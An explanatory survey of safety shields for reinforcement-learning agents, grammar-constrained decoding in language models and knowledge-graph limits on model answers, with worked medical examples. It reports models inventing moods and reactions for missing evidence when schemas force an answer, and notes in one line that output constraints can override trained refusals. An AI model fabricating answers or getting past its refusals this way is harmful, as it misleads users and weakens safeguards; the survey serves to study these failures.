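*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of this general kind can both keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a safe agent. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter room A or room B. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes a crash, and the limit on crash risk is 50 percent. A robot that takes the dangerous action only in room A meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in room B. A shield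 that never interferes with either robot must allow the dangerous action in both rooms, so it also allows a robot that takes it in both and crashes every time.

### Shields for a world known only within bounds

All these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model, which developers usually have to estimate. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a range and design the shield for the worst values in that range.

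Suppose an action led to a crash in 2 of 100 trials, and the limit on crash risk is 5 percent. A shield that relies on the 2 percent estimate would allow the action. The robust shield blocks it because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. After 200 crashes in 10,000 trials, the interval narrows to between 1.7 and 2.3 percent, and the robust shield allows the action too. A full model contains many such intervals, and each has to be wider than in this example so that all of them are likely to contain the true probabilities at once.

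The shield also gives the agent a risk budget. Before acting, the agent must assign a risk to each state that could come next, and the average of these risks, calculated with the worst probabilities in the range, can't exceed the budget it has left. In the two-room example, the robot could assign a risk of 100 percent to room A and zero to room B, or the reverse, but not 100 percent to both. This avoids the problem that Heck and colleagues identified, because the shield accounts for what the agent would do in the room it didn't enter.

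Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every agent that obeys the shield stays below the risk limit. They set the ranges so that, with 95 percent confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities. In tests on small simulated problems, including a version of Pac-Man, agents with shields based on single estimates often exceeded the limit when data were limited. Agents with the robust shields stayed within it but earned lower rewards until more data were available. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each test used only 15 episodes to measure safety, so the proof is better evidence than the experiments.

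The proof assumes that developers can summarise the world in a finite number of states. For a robot arm, that summary would have to include everything relevant to safety, and the shield would still need accurate data on which state the arm was in. The proof's bounds on probabilities don't correct sensing errors, such as a camera locating a cup in the wrong place.

Trials alone also can't show that an event is impossible. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the crash probability could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. To rule crashes out, developers must either know every possible result of an action or assume that every possible result has at least some minimum probability. If they assume a minimum of 1 percent, 1,000 trials without a crash show almost conclusively that crashes are impossible. But if crashes happen once in 10,000 trials, the assumption is false and the guarantee doesn't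 hold.

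## Forcing a language model to follow a grammar

A shield for a robot needs a model of the world, which developers usually have to estimate. Controlling the form of a text is easier, because a set of rules called a grammar can define exactly which texts are valid. While a language model writes, constrained decoding enforces the grammar by blocking every next token that would break it.

Developers mostly use constrained decoding when another program has to read the output, since one missing bracket can make that program fail. The usual format is JSON, which pairs names with values, as in {"answer": "no"}. The curated source is a schema, written by the developer, that lists the fields and the values each one may hold. Software converts the schema into a grammar. Constrained decoding can also limit a model to facts stored in a knowledge graph.

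### Masking one token at a time

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Constrained decoding changes each step as follows.

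1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. A checker marks the tokens that could still lead to a valid text.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws the next token from the result.

Suppose the output must be a JSON object, which starts with a brace, or a list, which starts with a square bracket. These made-up probabilities show how this rule affects the choice of first token.

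| First token | Model's probability | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| { | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| [ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

In symbols, an allowed token with probability p gets the new probability

q = p / α

where α is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, here 0.15.

Tokens rarely match the units of a grammar, so the checker also has to track half-finished words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small formal language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. Once the model has written "(bv", the next token has to continue one of those three words.

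Checking tokens against the grammar can be slow, because a simple checker would test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, note that recent vocabularies contain between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. Their method does most of this work in advance and computes the mask of allowed tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods.

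### What the mask guarantees

If the checker is exact and the model finishes its text, the text is certain to follow the grammar, and no prompt or further training can weaken this constraint. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the guarantee is about the decoding procedure and doesn't ensure that the text will ever end or that a generated program will do what it should.

Both conditions can fail in practice. Li and colleagues point out that Syncode, a widely used checker, looks only a short way ahead to save time, and so lets some invalid tokens through. A model can also keep opening new braces until it runs out of space, even though each token is valid when it is added. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, none of the popular systems guarantees a valid result within a fixed number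 of tokens. Their method does, because it also blocks any token that would leave the model unable to finish in the remaining space.

The mask doesn't guarantee that the content is true. For example, {"answer": "yes"} and {"answer": "no"} are both valid, whichever is right. In its developer guide to *Structured Outputs*, a commercial version of this technique, OpenAI promises that the model won't leave out a required field or choose a value that isn't on the list. OpenAI also warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and that the model may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the schema.

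### How masking distorts the model's answers

A mask can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the grammar allows only "Yes" or "No" with nothing after it. The model starts with either word with probability 0.5. After "Yes", it nearly always adds a condition, such as "but only if your doctor agrees", and it stops there with a probability of only 0.02. After "No", it stops with probability 0.9. (These numbers are made up.)

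Without a mask, the model writes a bare "Yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and a bare "No" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other 54 percent of its answers are too long to be valid. Correct conditioning means discarding the invalid answers and keeping the valid ones in their original proportions. "Yes" then gets 0.01 / 0.46, or about 2 percent, and "No" gets about 98 percent.

Masking gives a different result. The mask allows both words as the first token, so each keeps its probability of 0.5. If the model writes "Yes", the mask then blocks the comma that would introduce the condition, so the model can only stop.

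| | "Yes" | "No" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| Token-by-token masking | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Correct conditioning | 2% | 98% | 0% |

Masking has turned a heavily qualified "yes" into a plain one, and a reader can't tell from the output that a condition is missing. "Correct" here means only faithful to the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

The distortion arises because the checker tests only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes masking as treating every allowed token as equally likely to lead to a valid text. To condition correctly, a program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without masking, would produce a valid text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the same requirement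 formally.

Özgü and colleagues give an example in which the grammar accepts strings of five digits, each 0 or 1, but a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. If the model picks every digit at random, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The simplest way to condition correctly is to let the model write without a mask and try again whenever the result is invalid. In the warfarin example, this takes about two attempts on average. With a complicated grammar, almost every attempt may fail, so several groups have looked for faster approximations. Dang and colleagues generate many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly drop those unlikely to end up valid. They estimate the chance of a valid ending with a simpler statistical model that imitates the language model and for which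 this chance can be calculated exactly.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small correction to the token probabilities. They collect 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, record which are valid, and fit a model that predicts validity from the checker's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. The results were four to five times closer to correct conditioning than those from masking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask already allows, so an error in it can make an answer less faithful to the language model but can't make the answer invalid.

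### Counting the cost of each step

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the effect of masking with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This number is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. They call α, the total probability of the allowed tokens, the feasible mass. Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by 1/α, so the divergence at one step is simply

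KL = log(1/α)

If the allowed tokens already have nearly all the probability, α is close to 1 and the step adds almost nothing to the KL divergence of the masked model from the unmasked one. If they have 2 percent, the step adds log 50, or 3.9. The total divergence is the sum over a text's steps, averaged over the texts that the masked model writes.

The same calculation shows which texts gain. A valid text that had probability P without the mask now has probability

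P / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

where the subscripts number the steps. In the warfarin example, every first token with any probability is allowed, so α₁ = 1. At the next step, α is 0.02 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Masking therefore multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 50, and that of "No" by only 1.1. Texts that the model would have been reluctant to finish gain the most.

Reddy and colleagues prove that each masked step is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the grammar at that step. But these steps together don't produce the smallest total change. In the warfarin example, the total KL divergence from the original model is (3.91 + 0.11) / 2 = 2.01 with masking, compared with only log(1/0.46) = 0.78 with correct conditioning.

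The KL divergence therefore includes a part that no method can avoid, and it can be large even when masking causes no distortion. Suppose every valid answer starts with a brace, and the model gives that brace a probability of 0.001. Forcing the brace adds 6.9 nats, far more than anything in the warfarin example. Correct conditioning would also force the brace, and the proportions among the valid answers stay the same.

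The brace can still do harm, because the model has to continue from an opening it would almost never have produced. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the question was "If 3(2x-1) = 81, what is x?" and the schema had room only for a final answer. The constrained model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It seems to have stopped halfway through the calculation because the format left no room for the remaining steps.

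They fix this by letting the model draft an answer freely. The program then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the structured answer with the mask on. The grammar is as strict as before, but having the draft in the prompt makes the allowed tokens much more probable. With a draft, the model answered 14.

Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. The gain was larger for a model with a billion weights on grade-school mathematics, where the share rose from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. A draft also gives the model space to reason, so these gains don't show how much of the original loss came from the mask.

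### Does masking make answers less accurate?

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the effect of the mask separately from the effect of asking for a format. They gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: no required format, a prompt asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX, and the same prompt plus a mask.

In six open-weight models, asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the prompt alone. The mask raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but didn't make the answers more accurate.

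Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or nothing when asked to use a particular format, so the loss isn't inevitable. But one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, had a serious failure that its average doesn't show. On mathematics problems in the XML format, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points with the prompt alone and by 59.4 points with the mask. It often filled the answer field with a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution. The mask did no such damage with JSON, which suggests that the model's training had prepared it only for that format.

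*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found larger losses in models small enough to run on a phone. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights each answered 1,000 simple problems, such as ones about adding coloured balls to a box and removing them.

| | Valid output | Correct answer | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 61.5% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| JSON enforced by a mask | 100.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% |

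The fall from 19.7 to 11.0 percent overstates the practical loss, because many of the correct answers without the mask were in broken JSON that a program couldn't have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable was 12.0 percent without the mask and 11.0 percent with it. The greater danger is the increase in valid but wrong answers, shown in the last column. A program could have caught the 38.5 percent of outputs that were invalid without the mask and tried again, but the mask turned nearly all of these failures into wrong answers that pass every format check.

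Ray also had one of the models turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5 percent right when asked for JSON in the prompt, but only 48.0 percent when a mask enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both cases. Nearly all the extra errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

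The effect varied between models. SmolLM2, the largest of the three, became more accurate with the mask because it was very bad at writing JSON without one.

### A proof that masking does no harm

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask can't lower accuracy if it allows the correct answer and if the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning before the answer are the same with and without it. The proof uses the formula for how masking changes the probability of a text. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by a product of numbers that are at most 1, so that probability can't fall.

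The proof applies to the warfarin example. If "No" is the right answer, masking raises its probability from 45 to 50 percent, as the proof requires, but correct conditioning would raise it to 98 percent. The proof doesn't rule out this distortion because it compares masking with using no mask and counting every invalid answer as wrong. A developer who can discard invalid answers and try again would do far better than one who relies on the mask.

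Masking also raises the probability of the wrong answer, in this case from 1 to 50 percent. The proof covers only how often the model is right, but a user may prefer an obvious failure to a plausible mistake.

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with the proof. In their cleanest test, one model reasoned freely about grade-school mathematics problems, and another then put the answer into JSON, either with or without a mask, so the reasoning was identical in both conditions. The mask improved accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points for all nine models that did the reasoning.

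Some of the larger gains that Nguyen and colleagues report depend on how they scored the answers. They counted an answer as wrong even if it was correct JSON with formatting marks around it, though many programs would strip those marks off. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside JSON, its accuracy on the same problems was 0 percent without a mask and 86.7 percent with one. Only 0.2 percent of its unmasked outputs were in the required form.

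Building knowledge about the answer into the mask produced more useful gains. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.6 to 71.0 percent, while enforcing JSON alone made no difference. The rule fixed answers such as "h e n e", in which the model had found the right letters but put spaces between them.

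### How far the studies agree

The proof is consistent with the 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues found, because their experiment didn't meet the proof's conditions. Their mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that masking the reasoning can help or hurt. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, which counts as a failure in the proof.

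Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. If the model already wrote valid JSON every time, and the prompt and schema were identical, the mask would have had almost nothing to block, and accuracy could hardly have halved. Something else must have differed between the two runs, possibly the order of the fields or the spacing. A validity check normally accepts JSON fields in any order, but software that enforces a schema may require one order, as OpenAI's does. The mask would then block some correct answers in the form the model usually writes, and the proof would no longer apply. This is a guess, but Ray did find that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which program enforced the schema.

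All three studies support letting the model reason before it has to follow a format. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. In a smaller test by Ray, the model got 40.7 percent of answers right when the schema applied only after it had solved the problem, and 26.8 percent when the schema applied from the start. The studies differ on how much harm the mask does when a model has to reason inside the format. Most of their results come from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so they may not hold for the strongest models.

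Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to tasks where correctness depends partly on format, such as writing commands for other software. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) tested such a task on diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. In each round, the method conditions the model's current guesses on the whole grammar, so within that round it avoids the short-sightedness of token-by-token masking. It raised one model's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent.

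### When the schema leaves out the right answer

Everything so far assumes that the schema allows a correct answer. If it doesn't, the mask forces a false one. Suppose a program asks for the mood of the replies to a social media post, but the replies are missing. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 90 percent, "mixed" 6 percent, "positive" 3 percent and "negative" 1 percent. If the developer left "unknown" off the list, rescaling raises the other three to 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the program reports a mood for replies the model never saw. As with a gene missing from Reactome, more evidence can't restore an answer that the schema leaves out.

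*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. When the model could answer in ordinary prose, it invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the prompt asked for JSON with a required field for the mood and no way to decline, it invented a reaction in all 40. It never invented one when the prompt offered "insufficient evidence" as an option.

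That test imposed the format only through a prompt, so GPT-5.5 could have broken the format, but it gave a false answer instead. Telling it not to guess the mood made no difference while the field was required. Usman then enforced the schema with a mask on five smaller open-weight models, and they invented reactions in 98 to 100 percent of trials.

Those five models still invented a reaction every time after the schema was corrected so that the mask allowed "insufficient evidence". A few of them used that option for a less important field, the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it. Developers therefore need to provide the option and also test whether a model will use it.

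The type of field matters too. In another test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available.

OpenAI's system requires the model to fill in every field, so developers have to remember to allow "null", meaning no value, in any field whose answer might be missing. The order of the fields can also cause mistakes, because the model writes them in the order the schema lists them. If the answer comes before the explanation, the model has to give its answer before it has reasoned.

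Developers could catch some of these errors by recording the feasible mass at each choice. In the made-up example, it is only 0.10, which means the model put 90% of its probability on text the list doesn't allow. An auditor who sees only the finished JSON can't tell this. But the check would miss cases like GPT-5.5's, where the model follows a bad schema without a mask forcing it to. To find those, developers have to test the system on inputs for which no listed answer is right.

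Output constraints can also override a model's trained refusals, so developers should repeat their safety tests with the constraints switched on.

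## Letting a language model state only what a knowledge graph contains

A grammar limits the form of an answer but not most of its content. A knowledge graph can limit the content too. It stores facts as links between named things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The largest graphs hold many millions of links.

Developers use knowledge graphs in several ways, which protect users to very different degrees. A program can block the model from writing any fact that the graph doesn't contain. It can also look up relevant facts and add them to the prompt, or check the answer after the model has written it, but neither of these methods stops the model from writing an unlisted fact.

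### Paths in a prefix tree

Graph-constrained reasoning, a method published in 2025, makes a language model write a reasoning path, a chain of linked facts leading from something named in the question to a possible answer. The method blocks the model from including facts in the path that the knowledge graph does not contain.

1. The program finds the things that the question names and collects every path that starts from one of them, up to a set number of links.
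2. It turns the paths into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, which merges paths that begin the same way and branches where they differ.
3. A language model trained for this task writes a path. At each step, the program masks every token that doesn't continue a path in the tree.
4. The program keeps several of the most probable paths, and the model proposes an answer for each.
5. A general-purpose model reads the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer.

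The developers tested the method on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase, a general-knowledge graph. The output included a correct answer for about 92 percent of the WebQSP questions and 76 percent of the more complex CWQ questions.

They also report that the method never invents a fact in its reasoning. This follows from how the tree works, but it applies only to the reasoning paths. The mask doesn't constrain the model that writes the final answer, so that model can misread a path or add something from memory. A path in the graph can also be false or irrelevant to the question.

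The program will also miss an answer that lies more than a few links from its starting point. It has to limit path length because the number of paths grows quickly. If everything in the graph has 20 outgoing links, there are 400 two-link paths from a starting point and 8,000 three-link paths.

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes a similar method, in which the model must build its reasoning from a chain of connected facts.

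### An antidote in a five-link graph

Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, and Pradaxa is a brand name for another blood thinner, dabigatran. Suppose a graph contains only these links:

1. Coumadin → contains → warfarin
2. Warfarin → has antidote → vitamin K
3. Warfarin → treats → blood clots
4. Pradaxa → contains → dabigatran
5. Dabigatran → has antidote → idarucizumab

Suppose someone asks for the antidote to Coumadin. The tree holds only paths that start at Coumadin, so links 4 and 5 are not in it. Suppose also that the model always chooses "has antidote" after "warfarin" if the tree allows it. In this example, with made-up numbers, the model without a mask would then write vitamin K with a probability of 90 percent, protamine (the antidote to heparin) with 7 percent, and idarucizumab with 3 percent.

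The table shows what happens if link 2 is missing, or if someone adds a false link from warfarin to idarucizumab, which doesn't reverse warfarin.

| Graph | What the tree allows after "warfarin" | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|
| All five links | Antidote vitamin K; treats blood clots | Vitamin K |
| Link 2 missing | Treats blood clots | Blood clots |
| False link added | Antidote vitamin K or idarucizumab; treats blood clots | Vitamin K (97%) or idarucizumab (3%) |
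| Link 2 missing and false link added | Antidote idarucizumab; treats blood clots | Idarucizumab |

When link 2 is missing, the model can't write a path to the antidote, even though it could name the antidote without the graph. The general-purpose model may still answer "vitamin K" from memory, but no path will support that answer.

The false link does little harm while the true one is present, because the model's own knowledge favours vitamin K. If the true link is also missing, the system recommends idarucizumab, which won't stop the bleeding, and cites a valid path for it. The low feasible mass is still a warning sign, since the model gave idarucizumab only 3 percent before masking.

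The graph is added after training, so training can't weaken the false link the way it might in P-NET. The only protection is that the model may select a different path.

### When links are missing

*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) measured the effect of missing links on WebQSP and CWQ by randomly removing between 20 and 80 percent of the links that lead to each correct answer. In the methods it compared, a language model explores the graph step by step and decides which links to follow, rather than having tokens blocked.

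One of these methods, Think-on-Graph, relies on the links already in the graph. The new method, XoG, also guesses missing links. It uses patterns in the rest of the graph to list likely links, and a language model picks from the list. The table shows the percentage of WebQSP questions that each method answered correctly.

| Language model | No graph | Think-on-Graph, full graph | Think-on-Graph, 40% removed | XoG, full graph | XoG, 40% removed |
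|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |

With 40 percent of the crucial links removed, all three models did worse with Think-on-Graph than with no graph. The loss was large for GPT-3.5 Turbo and small for the newer models. Blocking would probably cause at least as large a loss, because it gives the model less freedom to work around missing links, but this experiment didn't test it.

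XoG did better than using no graph in every case, although sometimes only slightly. On CWQ with 40 percent of the links removed, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 percent with XoG and 74.0 percent from memory alone.

Much of XoG's advantage comes from predicted links. When El Khatib and Difallah switched off the part that predicts where a link leads, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the damaged WebQSP graph fell from 77.6 to 62.0 percent. However, prediction means that a path may include a link no curator entered. In the antidote example, a program might predict that warfarin and dabigatran share an antidote because both are blood thinners. An auditor therefore needs to know which links in a path are predictions.

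A further test removed links from Wikidata, another general-knowledge graph, but left enough to answer every question. StructGPT, the best method not specially trained on such questions, scored 0.81 on the full graph (1 is perfect) and 0.40 on the incomplete one. XoG fell from 0.71 to 0.52. So these methods can fail even when the remaining links are sufficient.

All these gaps are artificial. El Khatib and Difallah note that real graphs have more gaps for obscure subjects, so the results may not carry over to a question about a rare disease.

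### Adding a graph to the prompt

When a program only adds facts from a graph to the prompt, the model's output can still include claims that are not in the graph. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, tested whether such facts help models answer medical questions. They used software to extract three graphs from the abstracts of medical papers: one on Alzheimer's disease, one on type 2 diabetes, and a third on research that deals with both. They then wrote 100 multiple-choice questions based on the third graph.

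| Model | Correct with no graph | With the Alzheimer's graph | With the graph on both diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79% | 88% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96% | 93% | 89% |

The questions came from the graph on both diseases, yet adding that graph made five of the seven models less accurate. Anuyah and colleagues suggest that facts close to the topic distracted the models when they didn't answer the question. Models that could already answer questions on the subject had little to gain from the graph, and it could still mislead them. Size doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Mistral 7B improved while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B lost at least 16 points.

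On 110 harder questions, about facts found in both the Alzheimer's and diabetes graphs, Mixtral improved from 46 to 57 percent when it had all three graphs, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61 to 48 percent.

The smaller differences are uncertain because each figure averages only three runs with different settings for randomness. The answer key also came from automatically extracted facts, so an extraction error could make a wrong answer count as correct. The study still gives developers good reason to test a model with and without a graph before assuming the graph helps.

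### Checking the answer against a graph

A checker lets the model write freely and looks for mistakes afterwards. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called FAITH. A language model first splits a medical answer into simple claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". FAITH then finds each claim's two concepts in a medical knowledge graph and looks for the shortest path between them. It scores the claim by the length of the path and by how closely the path's links match the claim's meaning. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

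The graph was UMLS, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has over 23 million links between 3.4 million concepts. Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and the correlation between their ratings and FAITH's scores was 0.70, higher than for any other automatic method in the study. FAITH was less reliable at finding specific errors, identifying 59 percent of the claims that clinicians marked as the most incorrect in each flawed answer.

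Zhou and colleagues then damaged the graph in three ways. They deleted 20 percent of the links, deleted 20 percent of the concepts with all their links, or inserted false links amounting to 20 percent. They report that deleting concepts and inserting false links made FAITH worse, but they don't report such harm from deleting links alone.

The density of UMLS may explain this. Each concept has more than 13 links on average, so when one link is missing, there is often another route. But a false link can create a shortcut between unrelated concepts, which FAITH may then follow because it looks for the shortest path. A prefix tree that allows only short paths has fewer alternative routes, so Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't show that blocking would tolerate missing links as well as FAITH does.

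If FAITH can't find one of a claim's entities in the knowledge graph, it marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids calling a claim false just because the graph has a gap. But an answer with one well-supported claim and nine unverifiable ones is scored only on the supported claim, so users need to see how many claims FAITH left out.

### Hard and soft limits

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) sets out a theory of how strongly a graph should limit a model. A hard limit removes every answer that the graph doesn't support, while a soft limit only makes such answers less likely.

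They prove that no hard rule based only on an incomplete graph can keep every true answer and reject every false one. Their example is the question of when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won baseball's World Series. Suppose the graph links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but doesn't link the Giants to any championship. The answer "2014" might be true and missing from the graph, or it might be false. The graph is the same in both cases, so the rule has to make the same decision in both, and one will be wrong. A better search method can't solve this, because the graph doesn't contain the information.

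A model strictly limited to what the graph contains can give the right answer only if the graph has a complete path to it. If the path needs three links and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being present, the chance that all three are present is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. In practice, gaps often occur together, because when a drug is missing from the graph, all its links are missing too.

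For a soft limit, Li and Song multiply the model's own probability p for each answer by a penalty factor:

p × e^(−λE)

They then rescale the results to add up to 1. The penalty E is larger when the graph supports an answer less well, and λ sets how much the graph counts. They prove that, for a given average penalty, this method changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

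The worst version of the antidote graph lacks the link to vitamin K and has the false link to idarucizumab. E is 0 if the graph supports an answer and 1 if it doesn't.

| | Vitamin K | Protamine | Idarucizumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (λ = 0) | 90.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Soft limit (λ = 2) | 75.5% | 5.9% | 18.6% |
| Stronger soft limit (λ = 5) | 16.6% | 1.3% | 82.1% |
| Hard limit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

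Idarucizumab overtakes vitamin K when λ exceeds log(0.90/0.03), or 3.4. With λ at 2, the model's knowledge still outweighs the error in the graph.

The same setting does harm if the graph is complete and correct but the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives idarucizumab a probability of 90 percent and vitamin K 3 percent. With λ at 2, the system would still choose idarucizumab about three times in four, whereas a hard limit would rule it out. The right value of λ depends on how far developers trust the graph compared with the model. Li and Song argue that λ should be higher when the graph has better coverage, but they report no experiments to help set it.

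Their theory also separates answers the graph doesn't support from answers it contradicts, which should get a larger penalty. If the graph contained the fact that protamine does not reverse warfarin, developers could raise protamine's E to 3. With λ at 2, its probability would then fall from 5.9 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Some claims can't be expressed in the graph. The five-link graph, for example, can't record doses, so a missing link isn't evidence against any particular dose of vitamin K.

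Li and Song accept hard limits where a missing entry means "no". A hospital's complete list of the drugs it stocks would be an example. This assumption is hard to defend for medical knowledge in general, because missing information caused most of the errors in the test of Reactome. A system that allows unsupported answers can still search again, ask a person or decline to answer instead of presenting them as fact.

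### True, false or unknown

A filter can apply the same idea without probabilities by treating each condition in a question as true, false or unknown. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) proposes such a filter for lists of answers from a language model. The filter removes an answer only if the graph shows that a condition is false.

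Suppose the question asks for drugs that treat a certain disease and don't cause nausea.

| Condition | Link found in the graph | No link found |
|---|---|---|
| The drug treats the disease | True | Unknown |
| The drug does not cause nausea | False | Unknown |

The filter also checks that each answer is the right type of thing, assuming the graph records the type of everything in it. In the antidote example with link 2 missing, the filter would reject "blood clots" because it isn't a drug. It would keep vitamin K, but also protamine, because the graph would contain nothing about whether either one reverses warfarin.

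Kitzelmann tested the filter on Hetionet, a graph of drugs, diseases and side effects. Each test list mixed correct answers from the graph with wrong ones meant to imitate a language model's mistakes. For questions that only asked which drugs treat a disease, the filter raised the share of correct answers from 66 to 70 percent. For questions that also excluded drugs with a particular side effect, it raised the share from 17 to 62 percent, because the graph could show that many drugs had that side effect.

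After Kitzelmann randomly removed 10 percent of the relevant links, the 62 percent fell to 53 percent. The filter never removed a correct answer, but the design of the test guaranteed this by assuming that the graph contained no false facts. A false link to a side effect would make the filter reject a suitable drug.

The missing links are a safety problem. If the graph lacks the link between a drug and a dangerous side effect, the filter treats the condition as unknown and keeps the drug. Keeping the drug is reasonable for a researcher who wants candidates to investigate, but a system that recommends drugs to patients should send unknown cases to a pharmacist.

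### What an auditor gains from a cited path

Unlike an answer from the model's memory, a cited path gives an auditor a short list of facts to check. In the antidote example, the auditor can look up "warfarin has antidote idarucizumab" in a drug reference and find that it is wrong. Developers can then correct the link without retraining the model and search their records for other answers that used it.

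But the path may not be the reason for the answer. The model may have learned the answer in training and chosen a path that ends there, or it may not have used the path at all. GPT-5.5 answered 79 percent of the WebQSP questions without a graph, so a correct answer with a valid path is weak evidence that the path produced it. Li and Song likewise treat a path as part of the output and don't assume that it reveals the model's hidden computation.

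*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows how a system can come to rely on the language model's memory partway through answering a question. Its example asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for Best Actor. Many systems use the graph to find the directors but rely on the language model to decide who is American. The model may then include Tom Hooper, who is British, because the path from the award to Hooper is valid but does not include his nationality.

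Liu and colleagues' own system looks up nationality in the graph too. If it can't find a path to any candidate answers, it falls back on the model's memory. They therefore propose a score that distinguishes answers obtained entirely from the graph, partly from the graph, and entirely from memory. An auditor should ask for each answer to be labeled with its category, because an average score doesn't show which answers lack support. The label shows where the system got its information, but not how the language model used it.

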